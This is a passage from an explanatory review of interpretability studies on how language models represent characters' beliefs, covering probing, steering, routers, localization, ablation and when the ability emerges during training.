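|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| Yes | oat milk | no | no |
| No | almond milk | yes | no |
| No | oat milk | no | yes |

Whether the statement is true doesn't depend on what Noor saw, but whether she agrees with it depends on the first two columns together. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum of "Noor saw the swap" and "the statement says almond milk" separates the yeses from the noes in the last column. If a probe can still predict whether Noor agrees, the network must already have combined the two.

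The researchers trained one probe for each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct, using the head's activations at the last token. Outside the first few layers, the probes for many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most probes did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but those for a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80 per cent of the time.

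Zhu and colleagues then tried to steer the model by adding a direction θ to the output of the most informative heads:

new output = old output + α · σ · θ

Here α sets the strength of the push, and σ is the amount by which the activations normally vary along θ. The directions came from the weights of the probes, with random directions as a control. These are the results for questions about what the character believes, in per cent:

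| Direction added | True-belief stories right | False-belief stories right | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Towards "the character agrees" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Away from "the statement is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Towards "the character agrees, but it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |

The combined direction in the last row doubled accuracy on false beliefs but lowered accuracy on true beliefs by ten points. It worked less well in DeepSeek-7B, where accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47 to 74 per cent and accuracy on true beliefs fell from 73 to 63. The share of stories that DeepSeek-7B got right in both versions rose only from 37 to 38 per cent, so steering this model mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

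### Larger models and reworded prompts

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) extended the probing to twelve Pythia and Llama-2 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using the residual stream instead of single heads. The probes could predict whether the statement was true almost from the first layers, with 95 per cent accuracy even in the smallest model. A network that small can hardly follow such stories, so the wording probably reveals this label, because the true content is always whatever someone swapped in.

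The character's belief became readable only in the middle layers, and was easier to read in larger models. Probes reached about 80 per cent accuracy in Llama-2-13B but about 60 per cent in Pythia-12B, which was trained on about a seventh as much text. Fine-tuning for chat raised probe accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama model but made little difference in the 70-billion-parameter one.

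A probe with thousands of adjustable weights might find a pattern in almost any data. To check for this, the researchers retrained the probes on shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to chance. The probes also kept most of their original accuracy when the activations were first compressed to a few principal components, so they were evidently detecting something systematic.

But the probes for the character's belief were fragile. Adding ten random tokens before the statement, or an irrelevant second statement from another story, made them less accurate. Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story, which the researchers had expected to help, generally lowered accuracy too. Only stating Noor's initial belief outright improved it. None of these changes made the probes for the facts much less accurate. A monitor that reads a character's or user's beliefs from activations could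 therefore fail after a harmless change of wording.

Bortoletto and colleagues also steered the models, with a vector that requires no probes. For each layer, they averaged the difference between activations for right and wrong answers:

v = average of [ a(story, right answer) − a(story, wrong answer) ]

Adding this vector raised the share of stories for which Llama-2-13B-chat got both versions right from 47 to 91 per cent. With the method that Zhu and colleagues had used, the share was 59 per cent. The vector also helped on questions that had not been used to derive it. When the model had to infer a belief from a character's action, the share rose from 31 to 87 per cent.

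Accuracy rose on both true and false beliefs, so the vector did not simply tilt the model towards one answer. It might still represent something broader than perspective, such as whether an answer fits the story. When the researchers replaced the swap with an event that changes nothing, such as a musician starting to play, steering improved accuracy on these stories too. This suggests the broader reading, because a vector that only separated perspectives should have made little difference there. The researchers take the result as a sign that the vector does no harm.

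Similar methods have had mixed success with video. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, built GridToM, a set of short films in which two agents move between rooms and a closed door blocks their view. Steering raised the share of cases answered correctly in both versions from 0.8 to 22 per cent for LLaVA-Next-Video and from 23.6 to 31.2 per cent for Qwen2-VL. Independent coin flips would get both versions right 25 per cent of the time, so LLaVA-Next-Video was still below chance despite improving more.

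### Information that a network holds but does not use

*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) describes a negotiation in which a model, when asked what the other party wants, correctly answers firewood. When told only to continue the negotiation, it offers water. The information must be available somewhere in the network for the model to answer the question, but it does not guide the offer.

The same can happen within a single vector. Suppose a token's vector is

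h = t · u + b · v

where t records the true contents of the pitcher, b records what Noor thinks they are, and u and v are perpendicular directions. A probe along v recovers b perfectly. But if the later layers read the vector only along u, they never receive b, and changing it leaves the answer as it was. A network has little reason to erase information it doesn't need, so its vectors can contain many such leftovers.

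This may explain the most puzzling result in Zhu and colleagues' work, where intervening on the direction that best predicts the character's view had no more effect than intervening on a random one. They suggest instead that a stronger signal for the facts masked its effect. In either case, the probe's accuracy did not predict the intervention's effect.

The layers in which mental states appear can also depend on the method used to read the activations. To locate mental states, Li, Shi and Deng copied activations from a model that had read a dialogue into a second copy of the model, which had to answer questions about the speakers. In Llama-3-8B this worked best with activations from the first few layers. For one speaker's desires, accuracy was about 41 per cent at layer 2 and 2 per cent at layer 24. The probes found characters' beliefs in the middle layers, but the two results may not conflict.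 Early activations still contain the dialogue in nearly its original form, so the second copy may have worked out the desires for itself, which a linear probe is too simple to do.

The researchers then trained small additional sets of weights in those early layers until the second copy answered correctly. Human judges rated the use of theory of mind in the model's negotiation replies at 0.485 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.165. When additional weights were trained in all layers, the rating was only 0.310. The result is useful to anyone building a negotiator, but it comes from an altered network and is weak evidence of how the original one worked.

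### One format for Anna's blue and the real red

Steele and colleagues used interchange interventions to find out which information models rely on when they answer questions about texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They varied the order of the two sentences and ended the text in one of three ways:

- "Anna thinks the cup is", which calls for "blue".
- "In fact the cup is", which calls for "red".
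- "The cup is", which the models usually completed with the fact.

Without worked examples, base models (those with pretraining only) tended to repeat the last colour mentioned when asked for the real one. A few examples, with different verbs and sentence patterns from the test, mostly fixed this. The models that the researchers analysed then answered 82 to 100 per cent of the questions about Anna's belief correctly, and gave the real colour instead in at most 3 per cent.

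The researchers next looked for the part of the activations that controls the colour in the answer. Like Prakash and colleagues, they searched for a small set of directions to swap between two texts, here to change the answer from "blue" to "red". Their procedure is called distributed alignment search. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes how each trial rotates the activation vectors from both texts, swaps a few of their coordinates, and rotates them back.

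As *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) explains, the search adjusts the directions to make the predicted answer as probable as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. Steele and colleagues tested eight directions on texts left out of the search.

They then tested whether directions learned for one kind of question also control the answers to another. They measured transfer as the effect on the second kind divided by the effect on the first, after subtracting the effect of a random subspace from each. If a subspace changed 90 per cent of answers to the kind of question it was trained on and 81 per cent of answers to the other kind, and a random subspace changed none, the transfer would be 0.9.

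Steele and colleagues first compared beliefs that the text states with beliefs that the model has to infer from what a character saw. The experiments with the two painters had shown that inferred beliefs depend on what Carol saw, while stated beliefs hardly do. Yet in base models, directions trained on one kind of belief also controlled the other, with a transfer of 0.74 to 0.97. The team therefore concludes that both kinds fill the same value slot. For inferred beliefs, they assume that the lookback that Prakash and colleagues described fills the slot.

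Stated and inferred beliefs only approximately share "the same slot." Of the eight directions in each subspace, about three partly overlapped, with cosines of 0.53 to 0.59 (1 would mean identical), and the rest were nearly unrelated. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, directions trained on stated beliefs controlled inferred ones with a transfer of 0.47, while the reverse transfer was 0.89. Inferring a belief seems to require something more than representing a stated one.

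The second comparison was between belief and fact, and the subspaces hardly differed. Directions trained on what Anna thinks changed the answer about the real colour almost as effectively as directions trained on the real colour, and vice versa. Transfer was between 0.89 and 0.95 in the Qwen and Mistral models and averaged 0.87 in OLMo-2-7B. It stayed high at five depths in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and was 0.94 in the 14-billion-parameter version when the texts mentioned materials instead of colours. The slot carries "blue" or "red" in the same format whether that is the colour Anna believes or the real one.

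### The router

If the slot doesn't separate belief from fact, something else in the model must. Steele and colleagues looked for it at the end of the question, and designed an experiment with three possible outcomes.

In one example text, Anna believes the cup is blue, the cup is really red, and the last words are "The cup is". Without any intervention, the model outputs "red". The researchers then replaced the final token's vector along a few directions with the values from a second text, which asks about a belief concerning a different object of a different colour, such as a green box. If the copied part has no effect, the model should still output "red". If it contains the second text's answer, the model should output "green". If it contains only an instruction to read out the belief, the model should output "blue".

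In all three model families, the model output "blue" in every test case and never "green". The opposite experiment gave equally clear results. Copying a part from a question about a fact made the model output "red" when asked about Anna's belief. The copied directions determine whether the model reports a character's belief or the fact, but they don't specify the color.

The evidence suggests that models use two separate switches, one for selecting a character's belief and one for selecting the fact, rather than a single switch with two positions. The directions that select belief are nearly perpendicular to those that select fact, with cosines of at most 0.28. When the researchers used one in place of the other, the effect was at most 28 per cent of normal. They had set 30 per cent as the limit before running the Mistral and OLMo-2 experiments, and in those two families the effect was close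 to zero.

Copying activations shows that the router can redirect an answer. To find out whether the model relies on it in normal operation, the researchers removed it from runs that they had not otherwise altered:

h(new) = h − R Rᵀ h

where the columns of R are the router's directions, at right angles to one another.

| Model | Question about | Correct before, per cent | Correct after, per cent |
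|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | belief | 95.6 | 0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | fact | 100 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | belief | 60 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fact | 77 | 2 |

Removing the router for belief made the model give the fact, and removing the router for facts tended to make it give the belief. Removing eight random directions or the router for the other question had little effect. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because removing a subspace that the network doesn't normally use wouldn't do such damage. The result is more convincing for OLMo-2 than for Qwen, which got only 60 per cent of the belief questions right before anything was removed.

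The router also doesn't depend on one verb. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, a router trained on "believes" worked for "reckons" and "is convinced". *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, by the same researchers, extends the experiments to fiction and counterfactuals, which helps test whether any of this machinery is specific to minds.

A model may also have to track beliefs about beliefs. For example, if Ben thinks the cup is blue and Anna knows it is red, the model may have to complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, directions trained on simple beliefs also controlled these nested answers, with a transfer of 0.90, so the model seems to use the same slot for both. In the 14-billion-parameter base model, however, the nested question used a different router from the simple one, and neither router could replace the other. If other models also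 have separate routers, a model could be good at reporting what Ben thinks but bad at reporting what Anna thinks he thinks. Each result comes from a single model.

### A label that a probe can read

A finding by Steele and colleagues seems to contradict this account. They trained a probe on the vectors of the colour words to tell whether a colour came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the sentence about reality. The probe was right every time in layers 1 to 28 of the instruction-tuned Qwen model. A probe can therefore read the difference between belief and fact at the word "blue", although changing the slot there does not affect belief and fact differently.

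The two results concern different parts of the same vector. By the time the network processes "blue", attention has brought some information from "Anna believes" into the vector. A probe can use any of the vector's thousands of dimensions to find that information, but the intervention changes only the eight that control the colour. It therefore changes the answers about Anna and about reality in the same way, even though other dimensions still hold information that distinguishes them.

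The network may still use the label. When the question is about Anna, the router at the end of the text can lead the network to "blue" rather than "red" only if the two colours differ in some way the router can use. The label at the colour word could well be that difference. In lookback terms, the label would be part of the address and the router part of the pointer. Steele and colleagues consider this possible but did not test it, since they changed the final token's whole vector rather than the queries and keys that attention computes from it. Their claim that the separation happens in the routing is best taken narrowly, to mean that the slot does not contain the distinction and the router determines whether the network reports the belief or the fact.

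### Could the subspaces be an artefact?

The evidence for the slot and the router comes from models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and from three sentence templates with a small set of colours. Models with 3 billion parameters could not do the tasks reliably enough to study. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models answered well enough on only one of five samples of texts, although the transfer between belief and fact was similar in all five. The 14-billion-parameter model answered well enough on every sample. No character in these texts acts on a belief, so the results don't show how a model predicts that David will walk to the garage.

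The paper is also somewhat ambiguous about where the slot is. Its method description places the exchange at the answer token, but its results refer to the value token. If the network had already retrieved the colour before the exchange, a shared format would be less surprising, because "blue" as a belief and "blue" as a fact must both produce the same output word. The high transfer at a quarter of the network's depth makes it less likely that the colour had already been retrieved.

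One of the researchers' controls failed. Copying the router for belief into a question that already asks about a belief should change nothing, but in the Qwen models it disrupted some of the answers. In Mistral the control was uninformative, because the answer stayed the same in 66.7 per cent of cases, compared with 63.3 per cent with a random subspace. Steele and colleagues traced the problem in Qwen to texts that put the copied activations slightly outside their usual range. A network may react to unusual activations in ways that reveal little about its normal behaviour, a known hazard that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines in general.

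A more fundamental objection applies to every study that searches for a controlling subspace. The search adjusts its directions until the intervention works, so its success might reflect the power of the search and not the structure of the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. They also showed that, in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, their mappings made interventions succeed 100 per cent of the time on a task that requires a model to name the right person in a sentence.

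Steele and colleagues reply that they allowed only linear mappings with perpendicular directions, to which the proof does not apply, and that they measured every effect against random subspaces. They also point to results that the search was not designed to produce. They searched for directions that control answers about belief, and found that those directions control answers about facts. The search was also not set up to make the two routers nearly perpendicular, or to find directions whose removal would ruin an ordinary run.

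This is a good reply, but a search restricted to linear mappings could miss information that is encoded non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some information this way. The restriction is still reasonable, because *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a large pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. A linear search can also appear to find a variable that the network doesn't have. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear mappings create this illusion by connecting unrelated features. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The risk grew when the researchers added a further linear transformation to a pure rotation. Steele and colleagues used only a rotation, and their removal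 experiment further guards against this error for the router. They report no such experiment for the value slot, so the evidence that the model uses the slot in normal operation is weaker.

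## Whether the machinery is specific to minds

### The false-photograph control

Suppose someone photographed the wine before Marta moved it. Asking where the wine is in the photograph is much like asking where David thinks it is. Both questions require the reader to ignore where the wine is now and report where it was, but a photograph has no mind. Deborah Zaitchik gave preschool children photograph tasks like this in 1990, and brain researchers later used them as a control for false-belief stories. A dedicated model of minds should matter for the question about David but not for the one about the photograph.

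The photograph and wine stories don't match perfectly. David has a false belief about the present, while an old photograph is an accurate record of the past. Readers are also told when the photograph was taken, but they have to work out that David missed the move. So finding components that a model uses for both stories doesn't rule out a separate component that works out what David saw.

Sahin (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, applied the control to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with prompts that varied the character's belief, the true state of the world and the correct answer. In an ordinary false-belief question, the character's belief and the correct answer coincide, so a head that only tracks the correct answer would seem to track the belief. Sahin used causal mediation to find the heads that affect the answer. This method changes the activity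 of one component and measures how the answer changes.

One group of attention heads in the middle layers tracked whether an initial representation still matched the world. These heads influenced the answer both when the representation was a belief and when it was a photograph. A separate group in later layers retrieved the answer word. Sahin concludes that the model may solve false-belief tasks with a general mechanism for detecting mismatches between representations and reality.

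This is the most direct test of the photograph prediction, and the result favours general machinery. But it comes from an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College and covers only one model, so it needs replication.

### Paintings, hypotheticals and yesterday

Text departs from the present facts in many other ways. A cup can be blue in reality, green in a painting, red yesterday and brown in a dream. Formal semantics, which uses logic to describe meaning, treats these contexts separately because they permit different inferences. Belief is a special case, since someone can believe that Mark Twain was witty without believing that Samuel Clemens was, although they were the same man. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier argued instead that people handle all these contexts in the same way, by opening a "mental space" in which things can have different properties.

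*One mechanism for many mental spaces* tests which description fits language models. A typical text gives a cup one colour in reality and another in a painting, and then mentions the cup again. At the last mention of the object, the researchers searched for directions that control which colour the model names. They trained the directions on one type of context, such as hypotheticals, and applied them unchanged to others, such as beliefs or the past.

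On the scale that Steele and colleagues used for belief and fact, where 1 means full control, transfer averaged 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. The researchers had decided in advance to count 0.7 as a shared mechanism. Pythia passed easily, but Qwen and Falcon3 each fell slightly below 0.7 in at least one of three repetitions. Directions trained on the past also worked for the future, which was not in the original set, switching the colour in 81 to 90 per cent of cases, compared with about 30 per cent for random directions.

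In all three models, transfer between belief and hypotheticals was slightly higher than the usual transfer between different classes of context. If the models had machinery dedicated to minds, this transfer should have been lower. However, the texts include no cases where someone believes something about Mark Twain but not about Samuel Clemens, not knowing they are the same person, so the results don't show whether the models follow the special logic of belief.

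Directions trained on paintings were the exception, transferring less well than the rest in all three models. This fits poorly with Sahin's result, because a painting is the closest thing in these texts to a photograph. It doesn't contradict that result, since the transfer was only weaker and a painting need not be out of date. Still, it is too early to say that models treat pictures and beliefs in exactly the same way.

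The transfer scores may also overstate how much machinery the contexts share. The search rewarded directions that made the model name the colour from the other text, so directions that only carry a colour could also score well. Models are already known to store colours in the same format for beliefs and facts. The researchers tested this possibility with paintings, by copying activations from a text with different colours. The model mostly named the painted colour from its own text, as it should if the directions select a context. If transfer between beliefs and the past passed the same test, the case for a shared selector would be much stronger.

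Experiments on larger models suggest that there may not be a single mechanism. When a text says what Alice used to believe and what she believes now, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-2-7B use a different router for each belief, and neither router affected answers about the other belief. Both beliefs share one value slot, although this was measured only in Qwen2.5-14B. A painting of a photograph also has its own router, separate from the one used for a painting or photograph alone. Two questions about Alice's mind can thus depend on separate routers, while in the smaller models a belief and a hypothetical largely share the directions that control them. The boundaries between mechanisms in these networks don't seem to match the distinction between minds and everything else.

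All of these experiments test which value a model reports, but using the value may depend on something else. In another test, the prompt included a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, altering the directions that control the reported colour changed the colour every time but never the recipient. Altering directions trained on the recipient changed the recipient every time and the colour in 32 per cent of cases. The two were less separate in Falcon3, where the directions for colour also changed the recipient in 49 per cent of cases. A model could therefore use general machinery to report what David thinks and something different to predict where he will go.

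### Searching the whole network

Looking at a few heads or directions could miss specialised parts elsewhere. Functional localization, a method borrowed from brain research, searches the whole network. Researchers present target stories that require an ability and control stories that don't, and record every unit, meaning one number in the output of one layer. They then compute a t-statistic for each unit:

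t = (mean on target stories − mean on control stories) / √( s²(target)/n(target) + s²(control)/n(control) )

Here s² is the variance of the unit's activation and n is the number of stories. A large t means that the unit's activation differs between the two kinds of story by more than random variation would explain. The researchers ablate the highest-ranking units, meaning they set them to zero, and measure how much accuracy falls on other tasks. They also ablate an equal number of other units for comparison, because removing any part of a network may lower accuracy somewhat.

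AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, found units for language by contrasting sentences with lists of invented words. After they ablated the top 1 per cent, models continued "The quick brown fox" with gibberish, while ablating random units left the usual ending more or less intact. The method worked in all ten models they ablated. For theory of mind, they contrasted ten false-belief stories with ten false-photograph stories. Ablating the resulting units did more damage than ablating random ones in only four of ten models.

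Ten stories of each kind are enough to find the relevant regions in a human brain, but they may be too few for a language model. Llama-3-8B has 131,072 units by this count. Even if none distinguished belief stories from photograph stories, about 1,300 would pass a significance test at the 1 per cent level by chance, which is as many as the researchers ablated. The models also had no more than 13 billion parameters. For both reasons, AlKhamissi and colleagues' result is weak evidence for or against a theory-of-mind network.

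Larger models did not produce a clearer result. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) used the same twenty stories with 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, ranging from 3 to 90 billion parameters. On three benchmarks about false beliefs, ablating the top-ranked units in the language models did not lower scores significantly more than ablating random units or those that responded least. Ablating units found by contrasting hard with easy arithmetic lowered scores on these benchmarks more than ablating units found with the belief stories. A unit can evidently respond to beliefs without contributing much to the answer, just as a probe can find information that a network doesn't use.

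### Theory of mind and indirect language

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the method by using many more stories. They also asked whether theory of mind shares units with pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. For example, a driver stuck in traffic who says "Great, we'll be early" means they'll be late.

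Across 48 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, average accuracy on theory-of-mind tests correlated with average accuracy on pragmatics tests (r = 0.68), so a linear fit accounts for about 46 per cent of the variation. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than tests of grammar and simple inference did, after allowing for model size and fine-tuning. These results are compatible with shared machinery, but general reasoning ability could also raise both scores.

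For the ablations, GPT-5 wrote 1,400 stories modelled on materials from brain studies. One set contrasts false beliefs and desires with outdated pictures, descriptions and mechanical causes. Another pairs each story with two questions. In one example, Nora wants to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch turns her offer into 1 euro and Ben rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes about Nora's offer, and the control question is how much money he ends up with.

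The researchers ablated up to 1 per cent of the units in 20 models, choosing the units in eight ways. The table gives the average differences in log-odds, where a larger number means more damage.

| Comparison | Difference | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind: loss from ablating the localized units | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Theory of mind: extra loss compared with control units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
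| Pragmatics: loss from ablating the localized units | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Pragmatics: extra loss compared with control units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Grammar and inference: loss from ablating the localized units | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Loss on pragmatics minus loss on grammar and inference | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

Tsvilodub and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that theory of mind and pragmatics share units. That description is about right, because the specific effect is small. A model with 70 per cent accuracy on theory of mind would fall to about 64.5 per cent after losing the localized units and to about 66 per cent after losing the control units, so only about a quarter of the drop is specific to the localized units. The last row also does not show whether ablation hurts pragmatics more than it hurts language in general.

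Most of the specific effect comes from the stories about games. Ablating the units found with these stories caused an extra loss of 0.49 on theory of mind, but it was also the only ablation that clearly impaired grammar and inference. For the belief stories, the extra loss was 0.27 or 0.14, depending on the statistical method. In the other five cases, ablating the control units did slightly more damage on average. Tsvilodub and colleagues call it puzzling that these cases include the stories about irony and deception, which should have been especially useful for finding units that theory of mind and pragmatics share.

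In 13 of the models, the researchers also measured how the same ablations affected analogies and entity tracking, which here meant remembering what is in each of several boxes. Ablating units found with the belief or game stories impaired entity tracking about as much as theory of mind, and often more. The effect on analogies was smaller or less consistent. If the units served only to represent minds, ablating them should have had little effect on questions about boxes. A general mechanism for tracking which things go together would explain the result better.

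### Neurons for social reasoning

The best evidence for specialised machinery comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, divided into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of prompts with a small difference that changes the answer. If Ali has just won a competition, for instance, he feels joyful, and if he has just lost, he feels sad. The researchers scored every neuron in the feed-forward parts of the network:

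importance = (activation on the original − activation on the altered version) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with the neuron's activation. A neuron therefore scores high only if it both responds to the difference and influences the answer, whereas the t-statistic measures only the response.

For each task, the researchers selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons. The overlap between these sets averaged 12.9 per cent for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks from different domains. They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with those from the altered prompts and tested the model on another task. With neurons from a social task, accuracy fell by 7.9 percentage points on other social tasks and by 2.0 points on tasks from other domains. For formal reasoning, the corresponding losses were 32.0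 and 3.0 points. Social reasoning thus has partly separate neurons, but social tasks depend on one another's neurons less than tasks within any other domain do.

Han and colleagues used GPT-2 to test whether social tasks look related only because they share words about people and feelings. GPT-2 is an older model that represents the meanings of such words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons showed a division between language and everything else, but not between social, physical and formal reasoning. This makes shared vocabulary a less likely explanation, but the comparison can't settle the question because GPT-2 is much smaller than the other models.

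These results are compatible with Sahin's, because the two studies examined different parts of the network and mostly different abilities. Only one of the nine social tasks concerns beliefs. The others concern emotions, goals, relationships and norms, and none compares a false belief with an outdated photograph. A model could use general attention heads to retrieve where David last saw the wine, and specialised neurons to predict how he will feel when it isn't there. Such neurons would hold knowledge about people without being a system for tracking their perspectives.

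### Changing one parameter in 100,000

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for theory of mind in the parameters themselves. To find the parameters that matter, they used the Fisher information, which for each parameter θ is approximately

F(θ) = average over the stories of ( ∂loss/∂θ )²

The researchers estimated how much worse the model would get if a given parameter changed slightly. They selected the parameters with the highest estimates on theory-of-mind stories and excluded any that also ranked high on ordinary web text. They then replaced each remaining parameter with the average of the unselected parameters in the same matrix.

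Changing as little as 0.001 per cent of the parameters, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, substantially reduced accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks. Random changes had no such effect. However, the researchers tried several fractions for each model and reported the one that damaged theory of mind the most, so the results are close to the worst case.

Most of these models use rotary position encoding to represent the order of words. Before an attention head compares a query with a key, it divides each vector into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle that depends on the token's position:

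angle = p · B^(−2m/d)

Here p is the position, m is the number of the pair, d is the length of the vector and B is a large constant. When the head compares two tokens, only the difference between their positions affects the rotation, so the head can account for how far apart they are. Pairs with a high m rotate slowly, which may help preserve information over long distances. In the models that Wu and colleagues studied, the strongest activations were concentrated in particular slow pairs, the same pairs that the selected parameters affected.

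The change also disrupted the attention sink. Many heads direct most of their attention to a marker at the beginning of the text, which absorbs attention that would otherwise go to irrelevant words. Changing the selected parameters turned the marker's key closer to perpendicular to the queries. Attention then shifted to other tokens, and the heads mixed in the wrong information.

As one would expect, the damage extended beyond stories about beliefs. The models became worse at copying a sequence exactly, especially a long one, and most lost accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. In Jamba-1.5-Mini, which doesn't use rotary encoding, the procedure found no harmful set of parameters, and accuracy on theory of mind improved.

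A change that harms copying and general knowledge doesn't show where in the model social reasoning happens. If a model can no longer find "garage" earlier in the text, it will fail the question about David however well it represents his belief. Wu and colleagues point out that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, hardly changed. But perplexity is an average over all words, and many are easy to guess from the few words before them. A model could become much worse at finding information further back without its perplexity changing much.

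The selection procedure makes this explanation more plausible. It excludes parameters that matter for ordinary web text, so it favours those needed for something the stories require more often than web text does. That could equally be reasoning about minds or retrieving a particular detail from earlier in a text. Testing the changed models on false-photograph tasks would help distinguish the two.

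*npj Artificial Intelligence* published the study in August 2025. In a Neuroscience News article, Xu, one of the researchers, hopes that models could learn to activate only the parameters "in charge of a specific task". The experiment shows that answers about beliefs depend on the selected parameters, but not that those parameters are specific to beliefs. The results fit better with general machinery, since a model that retrieves beliefs through attention should fail when its attention is disrupted.

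### Shared machinery is not memorisation

A model without special machinery for minds may still use a general procedure rather than recite familiar stories. A calculator, for example, uses the same circuit to multiply prices and distances without having memorised the prices. Memorised patterns depend on the form of a story, so if a model relied on them, an intervention that works on one form should fail on others. Directions that carry over from a hypothetical to a belief, or heads that matter for both a belief and a photograph, are therefore evidence of a procedure that applies to many kinds of content.

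A shared procedure isn't necessarily a good one. A crude rule such as "name the place where the object was before" would also give the right answer for both David and the photograph. This is why it matters that Sahin varied the belief, the facts and the correct answer, and that *One mechanism for many mental spaces* randomised the order of the two statements. A model can have a general procedure and still follow a stock pattern when a story looks familiar enough, as may have happened with Adu's flower. The evidence counts against memorisation as the whole explanation, but memorisation could still cause particular errors.

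Most plausibly, general machinery keeps different versions of the facts apart and retrieves one of them, while some more specialised neurons supply knowledge about people. A dedicated component could still work out what someone saw, a step these experiments don't isolate. A better control for that step would be a story in which someone switches off a security camera before Marta moves the wine. The model would then have to infer what the camera missed, just as it infers what David missed, even though the camera has no mind.

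## When the ability appears during training

Most of the evidence about when the ability appears comes from the published checkpoints of two open model families, OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI and the older Pythia from the research group EleutherAI.

### Grammar long before beliefs

Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran the 192-passage test on 50 checkpoints of each OLMo 2 model, spread evenly over pretraining. They also tested grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

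OLMo 2 passed 80 per cent on BLiMP, a grammar test, after 0.05 per cent of its training tokens, but did better than chance on the belief test only after 12.5 per cent. The researchers describe this as about 25 times as long, but 12.5 divided by 0.05 is 250. Their appendix gives different figures for the 7-billion-parameter model, with grammar learned within 25 billion tokens and stable above-chance results on beliefs after at least 300 billion, a factor of 12. The 0.05 may be a misprint for 0.5. This model was trained on 3.9 trillion tokens, and 0.5 per cent of that is about 20 billion, which would fit both the appendix and the factor of 25. On any of these figures, beliefs took at least ten times as much text as grammar.

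The two milestones are not equally demanding, since one is 80 per cent and the other is anything better than guessing. The grammar score also stayed high once the model had reached it, whereas the belief score went up and down from one checkpoint to the next. And "better than chance" hides a lot, as the results at the end of pretraining show (in per cent correct, with the average of the four columns added):

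| OLMo 2 model | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25 | 29 | 77 | 75 | 52 |
| 7B | 4 | 56 | 100 | 69 | 57 |
| 13B | 54 | 94 | 90 | 19 | 64 |
| 32B | 83 | 98 | 75 | 35 | 73 |

Each of the four conditions has 48 passages. When the sentence was about David's actions, the 7B model got all 48 right if he had watched the move, but only 2 of 48 if he had missed it. It named the new place almost regardless of what he had seen. The 13B model has a different weakness. The word "thinks" makes it more likely to name the original place, even when David knows about the move.

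Kouwenhoven and colleagues therefore also used a stricter score, which counts a story as correct only if the model gets both final sentences right. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. The strict score can't exceed the lower of the two figures it combines, so the 7B model's is at most 4 per cent on false beliefs and the 13B model's is at most 19 per cent on true beliefs. By this standard, no OLMo 2 model had mastered the test by the end of pretraining, although the average score rose steadily with model size.

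### Size and text together

Rivière and colleagues compared OLMo 2 with Pythia to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text. The four Pythia models they used had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 299 billion tokens. The OLMo 2 models had 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and were trained on 3.9 to 5 trillion tokens.

Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, as did OLMo 2 1B, the smallest OLMo 2 model. Only OLMo 2 7B and 13B improved, and they did so towards the end of the main stage of pretraining. Neither model size nor the amount of training text can explain this alone, because Pythia 12B is nearly as large as OLMo 2 13B, and OLMo 2 1B was trained on 4 trillion tokens.

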